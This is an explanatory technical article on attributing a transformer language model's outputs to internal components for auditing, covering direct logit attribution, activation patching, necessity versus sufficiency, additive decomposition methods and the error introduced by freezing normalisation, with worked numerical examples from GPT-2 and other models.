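# Attributing a Model's Output to Its Internal Components for Auditing

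## What does it mean to say that a component produced an output?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in a text and scores every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. Component attribution traces one such output back to the internal parts of the network that produced it. It is part of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out what a trained network computes. Attribution is useful to auditors because some claims about a model are about its internal parts. For example, a developer may claim that a certain part makes the model refuse dangerous requests, or that no part tracks a loan applicant's sex.

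It is hard to say that one component produced an output, because all the components of a network can affect the output at once, and what each one does depends on the others. An analyst can measure how much a component added to the output, or how the output changes when the component is removed, and get different numbers for the same component on the same text.

### From text to scores

Nearly all large language models are transformers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the design in the order of computation. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. An embedding matrix then turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, the vector that the model keeps and updates at each token position.

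The stream passes through a stack of layers, each with a set of attention heads followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron). An attention head moves information between positions. It computes a weight for the current position and each earlier one, mixes their streams according to those weights, transforms the mixture with a learned matrix and adds the result to the current stream. An MLP layer works on one position at a time. It multiplies the stream by a matrix, puts each resulting number through a simple non-linear function, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the result back. The numbers between the two matrices are the layer's neurons. A part of the model counts as a component if one can isolate its output. Heads, MLP layers and neurons all qualify, and so do "features", which are patterns of activity that researchers extract with a separately trained network.

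After the last layer, the model normalises the stream at the final position. An unembedding matrix then turns the result into one raw score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities.

Attribution looks feasible because components add their outputs to the residual stream. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) stress that the stream is just the sum of the embedding and every output so far, and that the heads in a layer work independently and add up. No component overwrites the stream. A later component can delete something only by adding its negative, and they saw hints that some heads and neurons do this. The final stream is therefore an exact sum with one term per component. If the logits were a linear function of that sum, each component's share would be its term multiplied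 by the unembedding matrix. Elhage and colleagues set normalisation aside to reason this way, and the primer's corresponding formula also leaves out the final normalisation.

### Why no share stands alone

Real models do have that final step. Write z for the residual stream vector, d for its number of entries, and ⊙ for entry-by-entry multiplication. The older of the two common versions, LayerNorm, is

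LayerNorm(z) = γ ⊙ (z − μ) / σ + β, where μ = (1/d) Σ zᵢ and σ = √[(1/d) Σ (zᵢ − μ)²]

Here γ and β are vectors that the model learned in training. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, proposed a cheaper version without the subtraction of the mean, and models such as Llama 2 use it:

RMSNorm(z) = γ ⊙ z / RMS(z), where RMS(z) = √[(1/d) Σ zᵢ²]

The normalisation scale, σ or RMS(z), is computed from the whole stream, so every component affects the number that divides every other component's contribution.

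A stream with two entries shows the consequence. Suppose component A writes (3, 0), component B writes (0, 4), and the output is the first entry after RMSNorm with γ set to 1. The scale is √[(9 + 16)/2], about 3.54, and the output is 3/3.54, or 0.85. Without B, the scale falls to 2.12, which raises the output to 1.41. B therefore lowers the output by 0.57 even though it writes nothing to the first entry.

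Zhang and Sennrich describe the same fact geometrically. RMSNorm rescales its input to lie on a sphere of fixed size, then applies the learned gain γ. Doubling the whole stream therefore does not change the logits, and a component's effect depends only on its size and direction relative to the rest of the stream. Modern transformers also normalise the stream before each block of heads and each MLP layer, so the same dependence arises at each of these points.

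### The output in question, and a standard test case

Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so researchers usually explain a logit difference, the logit of one candidate token minus the logit of another. A difference of 3.56, for instance, makes the first token about 35 times as probable as the second, since e^3.56 is about 35. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) recommends this measure because it cancels anything that raises both logits equally. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) notes that it also detects components that work against the right answer.

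Many experiments test such measures on the same small task. Given "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to", a model should continue with "Alice", the indirect object. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced the task on GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. Its test sentences came from 15 templates filled with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 of these sentences, the model's logit for the right name exceeded its logit for the wrong name by 3.56 on average, and was higher in 99.3% of cases.

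*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), an audit of the same model on the same task, reports an accuracy of only 79.7%. The gap probably comes from the scoring. A model can rank Alice above Bob and still rank some third word above both, which a logit difference between the two names does not detect.

Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour to 26 heads. They called these heads a circuit, which means a set of components and connections that carries out a behaviour. Roughly, duplicate token heads detect at the second "Bob" that the name has already appeared. S-inhibition heads move this information to the end of the sentence, where it makes the name mover heads attend less to "Bob" and copy the remaining name to the output. Two "negative" name movers make that name less likely. Backup name movers normally do little of the copying, but they take over when an experimenter disables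 the regular name movers.

### Direct, indirect and total effect

A component's effect is the model's output with the component minus its output without it, so a component that raises the output has a positive effect. Some papers subtract in the opposite order, including *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023), whose definitions are otherwise close to the ones used here. Y stands for the output of the intact model.

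- Total effect = Y − Y(component removed, everything after it recomputed)
- Direct effect = Y − Y(component removed, all other components held at their original outputs, final normalisation recomputed)
- Indirect effect = Y − Y(component kept, later components set to the outputs they would have after its removal)

Removing a component means replacing its output with another value, such as zero, an average or the component's output on another text.

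To compute a direct effect, the analyst lets the model run normally and makes the exchange only at the end, so the outputs of later components don't change. For an attention head, *Successor Heads* (2023) describes subtracting the head's output from the final residual stream and adding the replacement. McGrath and colleagues also hold the normalisation scale constant, which makes the calculation linear but only approximates the direct effect as defined above. In the two-entry example, the direct effect of B is −0.57, but it would be zero with the scale held constant.

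The token position where a component acts determines which effects it can have. Only components at the final token position add to the vector that becomes the logits. The duplicate token heads of the name task act at the second "Bob", several tokens earlier, so their direct effect is zero and they can influence the answer only through other heads. A score that counts only direct effects would miss them.

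Direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect in a purely linear network, but not necessarily in a transformer, where the total can even be smaller than the direct effect. In an example from *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), a head has a direct effect of 0.5 on the right answer, but removing it lowers the logit difference by only 0.2 because changes elsewhere in the model make up the other 0.3. Researchers call this self-repair. In a 7-billion-parameter model of the Chinchilla family, McGrath and colleagues found that their measure of direct effect exceeded their measure of total effect for most prompts and layers. They had expected the opposite, since removing a layer should also damage the layers that depend on it.

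### Adding, being necessary, being enough

Someone who says that a component produced an output may be answering any of these:

- How much did this part add?
- How would the output change if it were gone?
- Would it be enough on its own?

The sum over components, or the direct effect, speaks to how much a part added. The other two questions are about necessity and sufficiency, and each needs its own experiment. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, write them as a pair of formulas. Let a be the text of interest, a′ a contrasting text (the same sentence with other names, say), and M the component or set of components under test:

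Necessity: Y(a, M from a) − Y(a, M from a′)

Sufficiency: Y(a′, M from a) − Y(a′, M from a′)

An auditor can test whether component M is necessary by corrupting it in a run that otherwise works and measuring how much of the behaviour disappears. The test for sufficiency starts from a run that fails, and the auditor restores M and measures how much of the behaviour returns.

Necessity and sufficiency do not imply each other. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) shows this with two hypothetical circuits in which components A and B feed a third. If the third fires only when A and B are both active, corrupting either one breaks the behaviour, but restoring only one does not bring it back, so each is necessary and neither is sufficient. If one active input is enough, each is sufficient and neither is necessary. Corrupting one then has no effect because the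 other still activates the third, and an analyst who tested only for necessity would report that neither matters.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues illustrate this second case with a standard example from the philosophy of causation. Two children, Suzy and Billy, each throw a rock at the same bottle, and it smashes when Suzy's rock hits it, just before Billy's gets there. If she had not thrown, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle anyway, so by the test of removal her throw made no difference, even though her rock clearly broke the bottle.

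GPT-2 small contains a case like that of Suzy and Billy, in which a backup can produce the effect if the actual cause is removed. When Wang and colleagues disabled all three name mover heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5% because the backup heads compensated. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested each group separately and got a necessity score of 0.14 for the name movers and 0.74 for the backups, even though the name movers produce the output in the intact model. When they held later heads at their original values to prevent compensation, the name movers scored higher, at 1.16 compared with 0.60 for the backups.

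Tests of sufficiency can mislead too. Wang and colleagues replaced every head outside their 26-head circuit with its average output on sentences with three unrelated names, and the circuit kept 87% of the full model's logit difference. But a smaller circuit, without the backup and negative heads, came even closer to the full model's score, so passing the test evidently does not single out one set of heads. They therefore also tested whether the circuit and the model behave alike when the same heads are removed from both. Random removals suggested that they do, but a search for bad cases found sets of heads whose removal made the two logit differences diverge by as much as 3.09, or 87% of the original difference.

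"On its own" also overstates the result, because the MLP layers stayed in place throughout and the model cannot do the task without those after the first layer. A component whose output restores a behaviour has usually drawn on a good deal of earlier computation that the test does not identify. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) notes that recovery after replacing some heads is an effect within the full model and does not prove that those heads form a sufficient subnetwork.

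*Matryoshka attribution* (2026) notes that, because components need not combine linearly, a complete causal account of n components would take 2ⁿ runs of the model, one for each combination of components. For the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, that is about 2 × 10⁴³ runs. Every practical method therefore measures a small selection of these runs or approximates them.

### Who would ask, and about what

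*Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines an audit as a systematic, independent and evidence-based evaluation, usually against standards fixed beforehand. Within an audit, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes verification, which checks whether a specific claim is true, from evaluation, which measures or analyses a system's properties. Component attribution could serve either, though its clearest use is to verify claims about mechanism.

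Developers audit their own models through internal teams, which usually see the most of the system. They also use outside assessors under contract. For example, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, has reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, and OpenAI and Anthropic have assessed each other's systems. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, both government bodies, have tested models before release. In the European Union, independent organisations called notified bodies check certain high-risk systems. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) explains that academic researchers and civil society groups mostly test publicly available systems from outside. Contracted work is about to grow, as *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026)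 reports that US AI labs have agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026.

A developer might tell an auditor that "the refusal came from these heads", meaning that a handful of attention heads made the model turn down a request for help with a weapon. If the claim is about what the heads added, the auditor would look for a large direct effect on the logit difference between a refusing first word and a complying one. If it means the heads were necessary, disabling them should make the model start to comply. If it means they were sufficient, copying their outputs into a run on a harmless request should make the model refuse that request too. The heads might pass one test and fail the others, so a developer could report only the test they passed without saying anything false.

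A lender might claim that a feature which tracks the applicant's sex plays no part in its model's recommendations. If an auditor removes the feature and the recommendations don't change, that is only weak evidence for the claim, because another component may take over when the feature is gone. In the same way, Suzy's rock breaks a bottle, but Billy's rock would have broken it a moment later if she hadn't thrown hers.

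## How does additive decomposition divide an output among components?

Additive decomposition writes a model's output as an exact sum with one term per component. The analyst runs the model once and records each component's output without removing any components, so this method takes the least compute to measure how much each one added.

### The identity

Since components only ever add to the residual stream, the final stream x at the last token position is

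x = e + Σ aᵢ + Σ mₗ

where e is the embedding, aᵢ is the output of head i and mₗ is the output of the MLP in layer l.

To connect this to an output, the analyst picks a readout direction w, the direction in the stream that raises that output. For the logit difference between two tokens, w is the first token's unembedding vector minus the second's, multiplied entry by entry by the learned gain γ. The dot product of w with a sum is the sum of the dot products, so

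w · x = w · e + Σ w · aᵢ + Σ w · mₗ

In a model with RMSNorm, dividing both sides by the normalisation scale gives the logit difference. LayerNorm also subtracts a mean, so the analyst subtracts each term's own mean before dividing. Its learned vector β adds a constant to the logit difference.

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) checks this identity on Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model. Each prompt contains twelve labelled sentences and a new one to label, and the output is the logit of the right label minus that of the wrong one. The sum of the terms matched the model's output with a mean error of 0.045, probably from rounding. The logit difference averaged 0.68. The heads in the last six layers contributed 0.66, the heads in layers 21 to 29 contributed 0.14, and the late MLPs contributed −0.11. An auditor can run the same check on a developer's figures. If the terms don't add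 up to the output, the developer has left something out or miscalculated.

### A worked example

This example again has a stream with two entries, but it has three components. The readout direction is (10, 0), which already includes the gain, and the final step divides by the root mean square of the stream.

| Component | Writes | Raw projection on (10, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 0) | 30 |
| B | (1, 0) | 10 |
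| C | (0, 4) | 0 |
| Whole stream | (4, 4) | 40 |

The root mean square of (4, 4) is 4, so the actual output is 40/4 = 10. The raw projections are exact, but they add up to 40 because they are taken from the stream before normalisation, so A's 30 can't be read as 30 logits.

Raw terms also can't be compared across prompts. Suppose that on a second prompt A and B write the same vectors as before, but C writes (0, 28). The stream is now (4, 28), its root mean square is 20 and the output is 40/20 = 2. A's raw projection is 30 on both prompts, though the output has fallen from 10 to 2. Within one prompt, the raw terms keep their proportions because the same number divides them all. Dividing each term by the observed root mean square puts it in the output's units, but this treats the root mean square as a constant and so leaves out C's effect on it.

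### Splitting the terms further

An MLP's output is a sum over its neurons. Each neuron contributes a fixed output vector multiplied by its activation, a single number that depends on the input. The neuron's term is that activation times the projection of its output vector on w.

A head's output is a sum over the positions it attends to. With αⱼ for the attention weight on position j, x̃ⱼ for the normalised stream there and W for the head's learned matrix,

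head output = Σⱼ αⱼ W x̃ⱼ

Projecting each piece onto w gives one term per source position. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) sums these terms over two stretches of the prompt to compare how much each stretch contributes to the next token. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) uses the same kind of term to score heads. Both omit the final normalisation, so their scores are raw in the sense of the example.

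The analyst chooses how finely to divide the output, and that choice changes the result. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) trained a model with GPT-2 small's design and divided its predictions among 46,080 pieces, counting each neuron and each of the 64 channels in every attention head's output as one piece. In the median prediction, 53 pieces were enough to reach 90% of the total. Counting whole heads instead of channels reduced that number to 24 and raised attention's share from 27% to 45%.

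How the analyst treats signs matters far more. Terms that push against the predicted token cancel most of those that push towards it. The median ratio of the opposing terms to the net result was 20 in this model and seven across 18 models. If the analyst ignores signs and counts the pieces that make up 90% of the absolute total, the count for the same predictions rises from 53 to 23,971. A statement such as "these components account for 90% of the output" therefore means little unless the developer specifies which total the percentage refers to.

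It is debatable whether the opposing terms belong in an explanation. Oskin regards them as maintenance of the stream. In his model, a fixed linear map of the incoming stream accounts for 74% of what a typical layer adds, regardless of which token comes next, and he searched for components that specifically suppress a rival token and found none. But in Qwen3-4B, *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* identifies 24 heads that write against the label the model has just seen. Disabling them together raised the logit difference by 1.39, compared with 0.22 for 24 random heads from the same layers. The negative name movers in GPT-2 small are similar. Oskin searched ordinary text, where heads that matter only on a narrow task would be easy to miss, so an auditor who discards negative terms may be discarding part of the mechanism.

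### Carrying the sum back through earlier layers

By the middle of the model, the stream at "Bob" also holds information that earlier heads moved there from other words, so the term for a source position doesn't isolate the contribution of the word at that position. To trace credit back to the input or to an early component, the analyst has to split the stream entering each layer into terms and pass each term through the layer separately.

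This works only if the layer is linear, so that the results for the separate terms add up to the result for their sum. Real layers aren't linear, but an analyst can make them so by holding certain quantities at the values they took in the run. A head with fixed attention weights takes a weighted sum of the streams it attends to. Holding the normalisation scale fixed turns normalisation into multiplication by a constant. Neurons are harder because each applies a nonlinear function to the total of its inputs, so the analyst needs a rule for dividing the result among those inputs.

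*DecompX* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2023) applied additive decomposition to BERT, an older kind of transformer, used here to classify text. It split the stream by input token and held the attention weights and normalisation scales fixed. It replaced each neuron's activation curve with a straight line through the origin and the neuron's actual operating point, which leaves the neuron's total output unchanged. It also divided the model's learned biases among the tokens, so the tokens' scores add up exactly to the score of the predicted class.

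They tested the scores by masking the highest-ranked tokens, which should reduce accuracy the most if the ranking is right. On a set of sentences labelled by sentiment, this cut accuracy to 40.8%, averaged over different amounts of masking, while the best rival method cut it only to 57.7%. When the model was given just the top 10% of tokens, its accuracy fell by 2.6 points. They didn't test large language models because they lacked the resources.

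*DePass* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to models that generate text, such as Llama. It holds the attention weights, normalisation scales and neuron activations fixed, and the analyst can start from tokens, heads, neurons or directions in the stream. It divides a neuron's output differently, giving each term a share proportional to eᵃ, where a is the amount the term contributes to the neuron's input.

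The choice of rule can change even the sign of a term's credit. Suppose one term contributes 2 to a neuron's input and another contributes −1, and the neuron passes on the total of 1 unchanged. The straight-line rule of DecompX credits the terms with 2 and −1. The exponential rule of DePass credits them with about 0.95 and 0.05, so the second term appears to raise the output slightly. Both pairs add up to 1. If a third term contributed 0, the exponential rule would still give it 11% of the output, since e⁰ is 1.

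Hong and colleagues compared three such rules on factual prompts in Llama-2-7B. Masking the top 10% of tokens under the exponential rule changed the probability of the right answer by 80.8%, compared with 64.8% and 59.4% under the two linear rules. They chose the exponential rule because it did best, but acknowledge that its origin is heuristic. The shares add up exactly to the output under all three rules, so an exact sum isn't enough to show which shares are right.

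The shares also depend on how the analyst groups the input. In one example, the tokens "Catal" and "onia" score 6.16 and 1.27, or 7.43 together. If the analyst treats "Catalonia" as one unit from the start, it scores 6.38, and the difference goes to the other words.

DePass nevertheless did well in its developers' tests. Removing heads and neurons that it ranked highly damaged Llama-2-7B more than removing those chosen by activation size or by a gradient-based estimate. In another test, Hong and colleagues put a false statement before a question and trained a linear classifier to detect untruthfulness in the stream. They then masked the tokens to which DePass attributed the classifier's output. On one set of factual questions, this raised Llama-2-7B's accuracy from 10.2% to 43.1%, while masking the tokens flagged by the classifier itself raised it to 25.7%. DePass did better in 10 of 12 combinations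 of model and dataset. The exceptions were both Qwen2 models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

Pushing every term forward is slow when there are thousands of them. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) instead starts from the unembedding vector of the token in question and carries it backwards through the network, which gives a readout direction for every earlier point in the residual stream. A component's score is the dot product of its output with the direction at that point, so one forward and one backward pass score every component. On a reading-comprehension dataset with Llama-3.1-8B, this took 129 seconds, compared with about 5,400 seconds each for DePass and patching.

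They also give credit to the parts of the network that DePass holds fixed. In current models, a neuron multiplies a gate by a content value, and the method sends half the credit through each while freezing the other. In an attention head, half the credit goes through the content that the head moves, with the attention weights frozen, and half goes through the calculation of those weights. The even split is a compromise because, in their tests, scores for input tokens were best with 50–70% of the credit on content, but scores for components were best with about 20%.

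However, the sum is no longer exact, because the team replaced the softmax that produces the weights with a stable linear approximation that loses some of the credit. On 200 factual prompts, the loss was about 2.3% per layer. When the calculation reached the input, the normalised gap between the scores and the logit was 0.73, compared with zero for an exact sum and 1.01 for a simple gradient method.

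Even so, the inexact method ranked tokens better than the exact one when Jantsch and colleagues compared them on Llama-3.1-8B. A method scores higher on their measure if keeping only the tokens it ranks highest preserves the answer and removing those tokens degrades it.

| Task | Layer-wise Target Propagation | DePass | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual statements | 28.1 | 16.3 | 8.6 |
| Reading comprehension | 74.8 | 59.2 | 1.8 |
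| Film reviews | 30.2 | −15.8 | 1.5 |

The developers of one of the methods ran this comparison, so an independent replication would be useful. The film-review result is still striking, because a method whose contributions sum exactly to the output did worse than chance.

Results for heads and neurons were mixed. Layer-wise Target Propagation scored 123.5 on factual statements, compared with 92.8 for the next best method. On the name task from GPT-2 small, it scored 86.9, while ranking heads by the size of their activations scored 92.9. The team also patched all 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B on the name task and compared the effects with the method's scores. The correlation was 0.80, and 14 of the top 20 heads were the same. The rank correlation over all heads was only 0.39. The team's explanation was that roughly 900 heads have almost no effect, so their order is mostly noise.

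### What an exact sum leaves open

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* calls its decomposition an accounting identity that does not test faithfulness. The terms always add up, but this doesn't show that the analyst has understood the model, because each term depends on earlier components and is attributed only to the last component that wrote it.

In its data, the same heads account for about a quarter of a change in output or more than four fifths, depending on the method. Changing the class of the sentence to be labelled moved the logit difference in Qwen3-4B by −1.33. The direct terms for the heads in layers 21 to 29 account for −0.36 of that, and those for the heads in the last six layers account for −1.12. But patching the outputs of layers 21 to 29 from the changed prompt into the original run reproduced −1.10 of the shift. The heads in layers 21 to 29 gather the labels, which later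 components use to write most of the answer.

Oskin also found that the later half of his model's layers received about twice as much direct credit as the earlier half. But removing the top 16 components of each half changed nearly the same share of predictions, 32% and 29%.

Erasure makes the terms even harder to interpret. In the worked example, suppose A had written (9, 0) and a later component had read this and erased most of it by writing (−6, 0). The final stream and the output would be the same as before, but A's raw projection would be 90 instead of 30, and the later component's would be −60. An analyst who looked only at A would think it was three times as important.

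Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, gave the first clear demonstration that this happens in a trained model, a transformer with four layers. (Direct logit attribution is the usual name for scoring components by their terms at the final layer.) They tracked how much of each component's output was still present in the stream at later points. If b is the output and s is the stream, the measure is

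projection ratio = (s · b) / ‖b‖²

which is 1 when the output is fully present and 0 when nothing is left of it. For one head in the first layer, the ratio stayed near 1 until the third layer, where it dropped to 0.12. Six of the eight heads there were writing in the opposite direction, and together they removed about 91% of the first head's output. When Janiak and colleagues hid that output from the part of the six heads that reads content, the ratio stayed at 0.91. The later heads were evidently responding to the first one, and did not just happen to write the opposite.

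This misled attribution in an easily missed way. Given "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the model predicts "bottom", and in the sum the first-layer head appears to favour "bottom" over "top". When the team fed that head 300 unrelated texts in place of the sentence, its apparent contribution hardly changed. The head's output points towards "bottom" whatever the text is about, and later heads delete most of that output. Three other prompts, built around the tokens "State", "Church" and a double underscore, gave the same result. Other heads with large terms on these prompts lost much of their apparent contribution when given unrelated text, as expected if they were using the prompt.

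The study covers one head in one small model. Later evidence from a much larger model is less direct. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) used ten maths problems to measure the angle between what each layer of Llama 3.1 70B adds and the stream it adds to. After a few early layers, most layers in the first half of the model wrote partly against the existing stream, which the researchers interpret as erasing. Around the middle this reversed, and later layers mostly strengthened what was there. They warn that the measure misses new information that a layer writes while it erases. It also can't show which component's output a layer is removing, so it can't correct a particular component's score.

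Janiak and colleagues recommend averaging over varied prompts with different right answers, so that a constant push towards one token cancels out. They also recommend patching components. Their input swap also gives auditors a test that takes little compute. If a developer attributes a refusal to a head, the auditor can feed that head unrelated text. If the head's term doesn't change, the head was not responding to the request.

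## What does freezing the normalisation do, and how large is the error?

Freezing the normalisation means dividing each component's term by the observed normalisation scale. This changes nothing as long as nobody intervenes on the model. When *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) replayed the recorded statistics of every LayerNorm in an otherwise untouched GPT-2 small, the logits matched the originals to within 0.001. The approximation matters when an analyst uses a frozen score to predict what the model would do without the component.

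### Two formulas for one component

Write r for the final stream, c for what one component adds to it, w for the readout direction and s(r) for the normalisation scale of r. Then

Direct logit attribution = w · c / s(r)

Direct effect = w · r / s(r) − w · (r − c) / s(r − c)

Only the direct effect recomputes the scale.

Direct logit attribution scores add up to the output because each is a term of the additive decomposition divided by the same number, the normalisation scale. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021) proved in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* that the split is also exact for LayerNorm, apart from the learned vector β. Direct effects generally don't add up to the output, because the scale changes depending on which component is removed.

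Subtracting the first formula from the second gives the error:

Direct effect − direct logit attribution = w · (r − c) × [1/s(r) − 1/s(r − c)]

The error is large when the rest of the stream contributes a lot to the output and removing the component greatly changes the scale. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) derives an equivalent expression for any change to the stream.

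### The worked example with the scale recomputed

In the three-component example, A writes (3, 0), B writes (1, 0), C writes (0, 4), and the readout direction is (10, 0). The scale is 4 and the output is 10.

| Component | Direct logit attribution | Scale without it | Output without it | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7.5 | 2.92 | 3.43 | 6.57 |
| B | 2.5 | 3.54 | 8.49 | 1.51 |
| C | 0 | 2.83 | 14.14 | −4.14 |
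| Sum | 10 | | | 3.94 |

C scores zero because it writes nothing along the readout direction, but it enlarges the scale and so lowers the output by 4.14. The frozen scores of A and B are too high because removing either one shrinks the scale, which amplifies what remains. C also ranks second by size of direct effect but last by direct logit attribution.

Freezing makes an even bigger difference to gradient-based methods, which measure how the output responds to a tiny change in each component. Suppose an analyst enlarges each component in turn by a tiny fraction and divides the change in output by that fraction. If the scale is recalculated each time, the results are 3.75 for A, 1.25 for B and −5 for C. These must add up to zero because enlarging all three components by the same fraction leaves a normalised output unchanged. If the scale is frozen, the results are again 7.5, 2.5 and 0.

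*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) freezes the scale on purpose because it treats the amplification of the remaining components as a form of self-repair, which makes an ordinary gradient understate what a component contributed. On that view, the frozen score is a reasonable measure of how much a component added, and the gap between the formulas isn't really an error. An auditor who accepts this argument can't also use the frozen score to claim what would happen if the component were removed.

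### Neurons that work through the scale

Real models contain components like C. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied what they call entropy neurons, and others call confidence neurons, in the last MLP layer. These neurons have unusually large output weights but write almost entirely in directions that the unembedding matrix maps to nearly zero. When such a neuron adds length to the stream, the scale grows and the differences between logits shrink. The model's prediction becomes less confident, but the top-ranked token rarely changes.

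To test this, Stolfo and colleagues replaced a neuron's activation with its average and measured how much the model's prediction loss changed, once with the final scale free to change and once with it frozen. They call the frozen version the "direct effect", the reverse of the usage here. The two measurements did not differ significantly for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but they differed substantially for six confidence neurons. In some cases, the frozen measurement captured only a small fraction of the effect. Since these neurons are in the last layer, no later component could have accounted for the rest. They also found similar neurons in other model families, including Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B.

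Such a neuron can matter to an audit even if it never changes the model's most likely token, because deployed models often sample tokens in proportion to their probabilities. Suppose a model is choosing between a refusing first word and a complying one. With a logit difference of 2 in favour of refusing, it refuses 88% of the time. If a confidence neuron reduces the difference to 1.5, the model refuses 82% of the time, although the neuron's direct logit attribution is close to zero.

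### The error measured in GPT-2

*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) compares the two formulas in ordinary GPT-2 small and in a version whose scale really is constant. That version replaces the standard deviation in each LayerNorm with a fixed number, its average over a batch of text. The rest of LayerNorm is linear, so it stays in place.

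Replacing every LayerNorm at once broke the model beyond repair, so the team replaced them one by one and trained the model for a few steps after each. They replaced the LayerNorms that feed the MLPs first, then those that feed the attention heads, and finally the one before the unembedding. A penalty during training kept the size of the residual stream similar across token positions. The process took 300 training steps for GPT-2 small and also worked on the three larger GPT-2 models, up to 1.5 billion parameters. On a filtered set of test texts, the loss of the modified models was 0.03 to 0.10 higher than that of the best version with LayerNorm.

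Baroni and colleagues then scored the attention heads of GPT-2 small with both formulas on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens. The output was the logit of the correct next token. They divided the average absolute gap between the two scores by the average size of the direct effect.

| Version of GPT-2 small | Mean error | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 49% | 30–66% |
| Trained further, LayerNorm kept | 58% | 39–75% |
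| Trained further, LayerNorm removed | 0% | 0% |

The error is zero when the scale is constant because the formulas are then identical. This confirms that the scale was the only source of the gap. The middle row shows that extra training alone doesn't reduce the error.

A mean error of 49% can be spread unevenly across heads. The worked example has an error of 50% by the same measure, and about two thirds of that comes from C. The score of A, the largest contributor, is only 14% too high. Baroni and colleagues give one figure for all heads together, so the errors in GPT-2 could be similarly uneven. They also found no consistent proportion between the error and the direct effect, so an auditor can't correct frozen scores by multiplying them all by the same number.

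The figure may not apply to logit differences either, which Baroni and colleagues did not include in their comparison. The error depends on how much the rest of the stream contributes to the output, and a single token's logit includes a part shared with other tokens that a logit difference cancels. In the name task, where the logit difference averages 3.56, a head whose removal shrinks the scale by 2% would have an error of only about 0.07. The percentage error would depend on the size of the head's own effect.

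Their modified models also allowed a clean test of the confidence neurons. In the original GPT-2 medium, disabling the top three reduced the entropy of the predictions, a measure of uncertainty, by more than 3% but changed the loss by only 0.1%. In the version without LayerNorm, the same neurons kept their large weights, but disabling them changed neither the entropy nor the loss.

### Attribution patching did not improve

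Baroni and colleagues expected attribution patching to benefit as well. Patching copies in an activation from another prompt, and attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the result without running the model once per patch. Normalisation seemed a likely source of the method's errors, because if a patch only lengthens or shortens the stream, the normalised output doesn't change and the gradient in that direction is zero.

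The team compared the estimates with real patching on 480 prompts from the name task. They patched the whole residual stream before each layer, where attribution patching is known to do badly. Removing LayerNorm made no clear difference. The average improvement was −0.026, with a standard deviation of 0.082 across layers. They concluded that the errors probably come from other nonlinear parts of the transformer.

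A mathematical analysis in *AtP* (2024) also suggests that freezing is not a general fix for this method. Freezing helps when the patched vector has the same length as the original but points in a very different direction, as can happen when an analyst patches the whole stream. It mostly hurts when the two vectors are close. Patching a single component usually moves the stream only a little, and in that case an ordinary gradient already accounts for the change in scale.

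### The modified model as a stand-in

If an auditor analyses the LayerNorm-free copy, the scores equal the copy's direct effects exactly, but the copy isn't the model that the developer deployed. Baroni and colleagues advise caution because the internals of the two models are similar but not identical.

The copies are overconfident. In GPT-2 medium, the average entropy of the predictions fell from 2.86 to 2.53, and losing the confidence neurons doesn't seem to explain all of the change in behaviour. The copies also handle the first token of a text differently. In ordinary GPT-2 models, its vector grows to nearly ten times the length of the others, and many heads attend heavily to it. Without LayerNorm, its length stays moderate, and the share of heads that give it at least 30% of their attention falls from 55% to 45%. On the unfiltered test set, three unusual texts out of 10,000 raised the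 largest copy's average loss to 130, compared with 2.4 for the original.

A head that produces a refusal in the copy may therefore have a smaller or different effect in the original. The copy can suggest which heads to examine, but the auditor still has to test them in the deployed model. Making the copy also requires training the model, which requires more access than reading its activations does.

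Later work has extended the removal method, though only at GPT-2's scale. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) removed all 25 normalisation steps from a model with a different attention function, and the loss rose by only 0.0087. *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* (2026) gradually removed normalisation from all four GPT-2 sizes. One of its variants keeps the final LayerNorm to stabilise the size of the residual stream. Direct logit attribution would still not be exact in that variant, because the error comes from the final LayerNorm's scale.

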